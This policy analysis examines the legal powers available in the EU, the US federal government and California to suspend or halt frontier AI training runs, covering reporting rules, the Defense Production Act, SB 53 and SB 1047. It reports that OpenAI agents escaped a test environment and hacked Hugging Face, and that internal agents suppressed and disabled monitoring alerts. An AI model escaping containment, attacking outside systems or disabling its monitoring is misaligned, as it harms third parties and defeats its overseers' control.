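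For a new model that has never been on sale, the argument against the Commission having the power to suspend training is stronger than the argument for it. The Commission has a much better case when a provider is further training a model that it already sells in Europe. The exclusion for models before release no longer applies, and the Commission's guidelines treat the further training as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an evaluation had found a serious risk, a request to suspend that training would look like ordinary mitigation. The provider could respond by starting a new pretraining run, which would create a new model to which the stronger argument against suspension would apply again.

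Milder measures would be easier to defend. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify what mitigation they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a provider has fixed its safety problems. Such limits could slow training that relies on live websites but would not affect the rest of the run.

Binding commitments may be the most practical route, though they depend on a provider being willing to offer one. If a provider offered during a structured dialogue to pause a training run, the Commission could make the pause binding. The provider could not then lawfully resume the run at will, and it would be poorly placed to challenge in court a pause it had proposed itself.

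### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The requests, which Mätzler notes were titled "Simple request for information", went to more than 30 providers. Cornelißen cites the Commission's explanation that one strand of requests concerned safety and security and the other mainly copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the first use of the new powers to the news outlet Euractiv without naming the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

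On 11 September, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, journalists asked the Commission how it could respond. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted by Cornelißen, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier did not mention stopping development.

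The requests became more pointed in October. On the 14th, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to Constantin, the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission might learn a good deal from the answers about how the companies train and test their models, even if it cannot give orders about either.

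According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems). Bot Mutiny reports that the panel's experts told Virkkunen that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices. Such concerns could support a qualified alert, but there is no public sign that the panel has adopted one.

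*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work, and civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement. By early December the Commission had apparently not announced an Article 92 evaluation, an Article 93 measure or a fine. It was still extending its procedures through a second draft regulation, which covered cases about AI systems rather than models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explained that, under that draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit on fines.

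Low staffing may partly explain the slow pace. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pisonero Hernández's slightly wider count, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, is 40 people working on AI safety out of 140 in the whole office. Nair reported on Forkast that the office has since advertised for about 40 more contract staff, including technologists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September. Even if all the new staff worked on safety, some 80 people would have to supervise more than 30 providers, several of which release new models every few months.

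Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He told Soares that the AI Office had the legal powers it needed and that the Commission should give it the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported wider criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

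The Commission has answered that the law is strong enough. In an AFP report published by Digital Journal, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU defended the Act by pointing to the threat of massive fines or even bans. According to Uuk, Virkkunen promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organizations.

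## Advance reporting of training runs and clusters under Executive Order 14110

For almost fifteen months, the United States had a reporting duty that was in some ways better suited to stopping a training run than the EU's. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information about large training runs whether or not the developer meant to sell the model. It also made owners of the largest computing clusters report the clusters' locations, while an EU notice can leave out where a run takes place. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had made the reporting permanent.

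### Models and machines

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

The first group was companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to do so. The order used this term for models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many subjects, and do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons. The companies had to report their ongoing and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model cause harm.

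The second group was any company, individual or other body that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Its members had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This was the most valuable part of the order for a halt, because an official with a full list of large clusters would know which buildings could house a frontier training run, even if the developer kept the project secret. The list would also include data center owners that train no models themselves and so would never send a notice about one.

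The order set thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own. The threshold for models was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster had to be reported if it sat in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips, and the threshold roughly covered clusters that could finish a 10^26-operation run within a month. A smaller cluster could do the same run more slowly, and then only the developer would have to report.

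Another part of section 4.2 told Commerce to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers' large training runs.

### From a survey to a permanent rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls and industrial surveys, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. BIS wanted continuous information, which a single survey could not provide, so its proposed rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September, would have required reports every quarter.

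The BIS rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", defined as American citizens and permanent residents, organizations set up under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. An American company would have had to report a training run in Norway, as would a foreign company training a model in Texas. They would have had to report the run whether or not they ever released the model, whereas the EU's law may not require notification for a research model that never leaves the laboratory.

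BIS changed several of the order's thresholds:

| | Order, interim | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster's network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
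| Cluster's site | A single data center | No such condition |

The last change meant that a company could no longer avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over neighboring buildings with fast links between them. The higher network speed threshold would have exempted some clusters with slower connections.

The first change could have led to more reporting or less. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. A large round of reinforcement learning on an existing model would therefore have needed its own report, which the EU duty apparently does not require. But a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and the same again for reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold, even though they used 1.6 × 10^26 operations in total. The proposal did not specify when to add stages together.

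A company with something to report would have emailed BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, listing what it planned to do in the six months after that date. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct a notice or answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to clarify anything BIS asked it to.

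For seven quarters after a company filed a report, it had to confirm in writing if it had no reportable activities. This would have helped an investigator, because a company that hid a run would have had to send the government a false statement, which is easier to prosecute than failing to report.

The reporting dates are at most 92 days apart, so any run that a company planned more than three months ahead would have appeared in a notice before it started. Developers of frontier models usually have to arrange chips and power much earlier than that. The system would have worked badly for late decisions. If a company with 100,000 idle H100s decided on 20 January to start a 29-day run on 1 February, the run would have ended at the start of March, but the notice would not have been due until 15 April. Under the EU's two-week deadline, the notice would be due on 3 February. The 30 days allowed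 for answering questions would also have been a problem, since that is one day longer than the whole run.

The questions had to cover at least training activities, model weights and red-team results, which came from the order, and other information about safety, reliability or national security concerns. The list left out the location and total computing power of clusters, even though the introduction to the proposal repeated that the order required companies to report both. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was only a minimum. But the regulation itself would not have required companies to report locations, so that duty would have depended on the order and on whoever drafted the questionnaire.

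BIS expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies, all of them large. It said that the 10^26 threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, and it estimated the total work for new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. That staff time would cost very little compared with a frontier run. By 2026 the threshold had become a weakness, since most of Anthropic's models that year, by the company's own account, took no more than 10^26 operations. This would have affected the cluster reports less, because they did not depend on the size of any one run.

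### The Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law about reporting AI training, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Section 4.2 of the order used the power in section 705 of the act, which allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to require reports and record-keeping, to inspect books, premises and property, and to take sworn testimony. This power expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated it to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. BIS regularly uses it to survey industries about their production, suppliers and finances.

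These are strong investigative powers. Besides learning about runs and locating clusters, BIS could in principle have sent an inspector into a data center to compare the machines with the report, or questioned an engineer under oath about whether a job had ended. That would have been a start on verification, which the EU's rules barely provide for. The proposed rule used neither inspections nor sworn testimony and relied on emails and questionnaires. An inspection would also have had to serve the administration or enforcement of the act, so a company could have contested one whose real purpose was to police a halt.

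Section 705 does not let anyone forbid, delay or attach conditions to a training run. A company that answered every question truthfully and on time could have trained whatever it liked. A person who willfully refuses to provide information can face a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives.

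BIS wanted the information for defense planning, not to stop anything. Its first stated reason was to find out "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of these models, so that military suppliers would have access to them. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for defense work, whether adversaries could disable or steal them, and whether the country should prepare for hostile uses of them.

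Title I of the act does give the president power to command companies. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* describes how the president can make them fill government orders ahead of others. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the president can also allocate materials, services and facilities and force companies to accept contracts. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production.

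The most plausible way for a president to halt a training run under the Defense Production Act would be to allocate the developer's data center to defense work, which would push the run off the machines. This would strain the law. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Courts have also become skeptical of agencies that claim vast authority from ambiguous wording. An order to leave the chips idle would be even harder to defend, because allocation is meant to put resources to use for national defense.

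In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company supplied its models on the Pentagon's terms, without Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, and called that an enormous escalation from Biden's use of the act. He also pointed out that Biden's precedent makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the act doesn't apply to AI.

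### Objections to using a defense law

Critics thought that even the reporting requirements stretched the Defense Production Act. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, argued in January 2025 that broader social worries, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had driven the order, which would make national defense a pretext. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warned that novel readings of the act endanger its legitimate use in real crises, and urged Congress to consider reforms before renewing it. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called the reporting requirements "overreach".

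The act's definition of national defense gives the critics some support. It lists military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activity, and a general-purpose chatbot is not obviously any of these. But BIS argued in its proposal that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the military would need more capable models to keep up with other countries. The act also links national defense to the international competitiveness of American industry, and it lets the president decide what information is "necessary or appropriate".

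The argument looks weak against the January 2024 survey, because BIS has long studied industries that matter to defense, and AI plainly does. The quarterly rule was more vulnerable to it. That rule had no end date, required detailed answers about safety tests, and looked more like regulating an industry than studying one. A judge might reasonably have wanted clearer permission from Congress. No court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump made it moot.

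### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked the order, along with others, on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that he did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In another order three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

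The proposed rule never took effect. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS did not issue a final rule in the three months before the order was revoked. There seems to be no public notice formally withdrawing the proposal, but a proposed rule is not binding even if it is never withdrawn.

The government probably still has the answers to the 2024 survey, though there seems to be no public account of what happened to them. Section 705 bars the government from publishing or disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. This protection is in the statute, so it outlived the order. BIS itself called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on storing it, since a file showing where the largest clusters are and how companies guard their weights would be useful to a foreign spy. It would be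 less useful to an American official trying to halt a run now, because the companies answered almost three years ago and have built and rented many clusters since.

A new survey would need very little new law. BIS's authority comes from the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation, and Trump's revocation changed neither, though he adjusted the delegation in March 2026. The law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls the 2012 order the government's "operating manual" for the act and describes the changes as an effort to clarify parts of the order. Trump's administration has also found the survey power useful elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration’s Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production*, an order on minerals authorized the head of a federal investment agency to carry out industrial base assessments.

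The survey power is among the parts of the act that expire unless Congress renews them, and the last extension that Rozenshtein mentions ran through September 2026. Congress has probably renewed the act since, because the administration was still invoking it in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. If so, BIS could send AI developers another mandatory survey under the general approval it already holds for such questionnaires. The first survey took 88 days to go out, and a second should take less time because the questions are already written. A permanent quarterly rule would take longer, because BIS would have to propose it and invite comments again.

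So the obstacle to another survey is mostly political. An administration whose party called the first survey overreach would have to change its mind, and do so well before it wanted to stop a training run, because the answers to a survey sent during an emergency would probably arrive after the run had ended.

### Voluntary arrangements in 2026

The Trump administration has since set up its own voluntary arrangements for advanced AI. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers of certain frontier models for voluntary early access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*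 (2026) noted that the access period was shorter than the 90 days in an earlier outline, and that the order explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how this works in practice because the framework implementing the June order is confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish it. From what is public, the reviews concern models close to release. They could help the government prepare for a dangerous model, but only after most of its training is done.

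The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came next, on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official name for AI in general.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor or evaluator would then assess the controls, and an independent board committee would receive all the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

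Nothing in the Accord is legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

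At first the Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
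| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors for a compliance review | 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on the board meeting is even weaker, because the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim to" hold it.

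The Accord improves on Biden's reporting in one respect. An auditor inside the company may be able to see whether its controls work, while BIS would have depended largely on what developers chose to tell it. Serious audits could make a company more likely to notice and stop a dangerous run. But the auditor's findings go to the company's board, and the published commitments do not require companies to tell the government about a planned run or the location of a cluster. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest companies that rent computing capacity to other AI developers, also did not sign.

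### No federal statute so far

As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have passed no law that requires developers to report training runs or clusters to the federal government. The White House has put more effort into limiting what the states can require. An order that Trump signed in December 2025, printed in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025), directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws. The commission does not seem to have adopted one, and a state could argue that a communications regulator has no authority over AI models.

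The White House has also proposed a national policy framework that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, listed it in July as not enacted. For a halt, the content of any federal standard would matter more than preemption itself. A standard modeled on section 4.2 would give the federal government the advance notice and cluster locations it now lacks. A weaker standard could provide neither and also end the reports that developers must send to California.

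## California's frontier AI law and its incident reports

Developers send reports to California under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, tell the state about dangers from models they use in-house, and report certain accidents. The state can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to comply, but SB 53 does not let any official delay or stop a training run or a release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, came closer to an off switch. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

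### Who has to report

California's *SB 53* defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This avoids a problem in the rule BIS proposed in 2024, which did not specify when to add these stages together.

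A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute. The status therefore begins on the first day of the run, before total compute passes 10^26. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train a frontier model without being subject to them.

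| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before release or at the same time |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
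| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery |
| Warn an authority, such as the police, of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery |

In the safety framework, the developer has to explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous and what it does then. It also has to explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft, when it uses outside testers, and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. The transparency report mostly describes the product, but a large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

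The internal-use summaries are the most unusual of these documents because they cover models the public may never see. It is uncertain whether EU rules cover models that stay inside the company. The summaries are confidential and go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They deal only with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

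These rules do not give the state advance notice of a training run. A developer does not have to report its planned compute, its start date or the location of its cluster. Suppose a large developer starts a 29-day run of slightly more than 10^26 operations on 1 March, using 100,000 H100 chips. The developer does not have to tell California about the run while it lasts. If it uses the finished model internally in April, its next quarterly summary might describe the resulting risks. If it releases the model in June, it could publish the transparency report the same day. The state might learn of the run sooner if there were an accident during training, but a developer that discovered one on day 10 would have until day 25 to report it, unless somebody was in imminent danger.

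Employees could tell the state sooner, but SB 53 protects only some of them. It forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments. The engineers who schedule jobs on a cluster know best when a run will start and who can end it, but many of them probably aren't covered. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking, but starting a large training run in secret is not illegal.

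### What officials can do with the reports

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, reviews them, and can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other agencies or the federal government. From 2027 it must publish an annual anonymized summary of them. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions. The attorney general can sue a large developer for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

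The law never requires developers to ask for approval, and they can publish a transparency report and release the model on the same day. It does not let officials suspend a training run, order a shutdown or enter a data center. In an analysis of the bill, California Assembly staff called it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and said it was much narrower than its predecessor.

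The penalty is also small compared with the cost of a run. At two dollars per chip-hour, renting 100,000 H100s for 29 days costs about 140 million dollars, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 1% of that cost. Frontier developers that are not large face no penalty under SB 53, even if they fail to report an incident.

The most useful provision for a halt is probably the requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to pause training when a model shows some dangerous ability, and then continues anyway, it breaks the law. The attorney general could then sue for the penalty, and might also use California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices, so a judge might order the company to pause as it promised.

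The problems with this route are that SB 53 does not require any developer to promise a pause and that a developer that has promised one can change its mind. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore drop the promise on the first day of a 29-day run and explain itself the day after the run ends. The state could pursue the company for a misleading statement if it announced in the meantime that the old promise still held, but the company could avoid this by saying nothing.

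### The shutdown clauses of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed. The enrolled text of the earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars, and to some large modifications of them. Four of its clauses dealt with shutting such models down:

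- Section 22602(k) defined a "full shutdown" as the end of the training of a covered model, and of the operation of the model and all its derivatives that the developer controlled.
- Section 22603(a)(2) required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began the initial training. When using it, the developer had to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.
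- Section 22603(a)(3)(H) required the developer's written safety protocol to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown.
- Section 22604(a)(6) required the operator of a large computing cluster to be able to promptly shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or operate models.

The definition in the first clause expressly includes training, so a developer would have needed a way to stop a model still being trained as well as one already in use by customers. The EU's power to withdraw a model, by contrast, covers only its supply. Copies outside the developer's control were exempt. This spared makers of open-weight models a duty they could not have met, but it also meant that those copies could keep running.

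The clause on clusters matters most when the developer refuses to stop, because it would have made a second company technically ready to end the run, at least where the developer rented its machines. Cluster operators would also have had to establish who their large customers were, how they paid and whether they intended to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and show them to the attorney general on request. The definition of a cluster used the same computing and network speeds as Biden's order, but it did not require the machines to be in a single data center.

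SB 1047 would not, however, have let any state official order a full shutdown directly. The attorney general would have had to sue over a violation and ask a judge for an injunction under section 22606(a)(4). Section 22603(c), for example, forbade a developer to release a model, or to use it for anything except training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because of the exception for training, this ban could not have ended a training run. To stop a run in progress, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had started without the safeguards the bill required, such as proper security or the shutdown capability itself, so a run would have been hard to stop if the developer had met those requirements on paper.

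The bill was still stronger than SB 53 in several respects. Developers had to publish a redacted safety protocol before initial training, which would have given an attentive official some hint that a run was coming. From 2026, they also had to hire an independent auditor every year. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute the first time and 30% after that, or $14 million and $42 million on a $140 million run. The bill was weakest on cluster operators, who faced at most $50,000 for a first violation, less than the chips in the example would earn their owner in twenty minutes.

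### The veto and the case for the bill

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting or make critical decisions, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems can do.

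He had been under pressure from his own party. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Wiener and the advocacy groups that sponsored SB 1047 argued that it required little that the leading companies had not already promised. The companies had told governments that they would test their models for severe dangers, and the bill would have made this a legal duty at a time when Congress was not acting. The high cost threshold was meant to exempt start-ups. According to the bill's findings, future AI development could create dangers, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction, if it lacks proper human control.

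Newsom's objection is reasonable against a safety law that uses size as its only test of danger, but it is much weaker against the shutdown clauses. If some small models are dangerous too, they also need attention, but their danger is a poor reason to let developers build large models without a reliable way to turn them off. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

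Between the two bills, Newsom convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and SB 53 follows the report's emphasis on transparency. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

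### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Pho reports that the state found the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, though one might expect a law about critical safety incidents to cover it.

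The definition explains why. An event is a critical safety incident if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

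The breach was plainly a loss of control, but there are no reports that it injured anyone, so it doesn't fit the third description. It doesn't fit the second because the damage was far below a billion dollars. The fourth is the closest, since an agent that breaks out of a test environment has certainly subverted a control. But an agent can do that by exploiting a software flaw, without deceiving anyone. Even if there was deception, the state would have had to show that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

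SB 1047 would probably have required a report. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the critical failure of a developer's technical controls. The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that it did, but the bill didn't require anyone to be hurt first. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

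This difference matters for a halt because a government is most likely to consider stopping a developer after a warning of this kind, when a model has shown that it can get out but has not yet done serious damage. SB 53 entitles the state to reports of most losses of control only after someone has been killed or injured. In July, Californian officials could read about the breach because OpenAI chose to announce it.

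OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026), but in August it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom asked state officials to look at widening the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", in the same executive order that revived the idea of a kill switch (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

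A later case fits the present definition better. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. The case is close to the fourth description because it occurred outside a test environment and involved the developer's own monitoring. Whether it counts depends on how far the agents deceived the company and how much the episode reveals about catastrophic risk. The public cannot easily learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

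Only the attorney general can go to court for the penalty, so outsiders who suspect a violation can do little except complain. Members of the public may report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to Boone, the case rests on broader state law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he says makes the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

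OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards since July, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with the attorney general's office. But the complaint accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. SB 53 gives the attorney general no new power to inspect a developer or demand its documents, so Bonta has to rely on his office's general investigative powers.

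The nuisance claim could do more to stop a training run than anything in SB 53. Courts can order a defendant to end a public nuisance, and in urgent cases a California judge can issue a temporary order within days. Bonta also objects in his complaint to how OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated" its models, so the complaint covers more than products on sale. If he persuaded a judge that a particular run endangered the public, the judge could in principle suspend it.

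That would be difficult in practice. No court seems to have treated the training of an AI model as a public nuisance. A judge would want evidence of a specific danger, and the state has no right to see a half-trained model before suing. The state would also have to know about the run. Bonta filed this suit almost four months after OpenAI announced the breach, about four times the length of the run in the example.

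### Checking what developers report

SB 53 relies on developers to assess their own risks and describe them honestly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a team under Scott Singer, defends this as a sensible first stage because the companies have most of the technical expertise. A government that regulates too early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. A disclosure law lets the state collect evidence in the meantime. The approach also needs public bodies to verify the companies' claims, and most of the report's advice is about making that verification effective.

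Some of the choices the report discusses are practical ones for the people now running the system, who must decide which companies the rules cover, how detailed the published frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports so that the serious ones get attention. Sorting would matter a great deal in an emergency, because a 24-hour warning is of little use if it goes unread. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since gone to work for the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic.

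Ziosi et al. say that California will have to go beyond SB 53. It needs more capacity to evaluate models independently, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to deal with recursive self-improvement. The drawback for a halt is that their approach assumes the state will have time to learn from the evidence and legislate. A government that needed to stop a run within a month would not have that time.

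The state has started to build the verification system with two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent verification organizations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia. Newsom's September order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete the groundwork for the registry.

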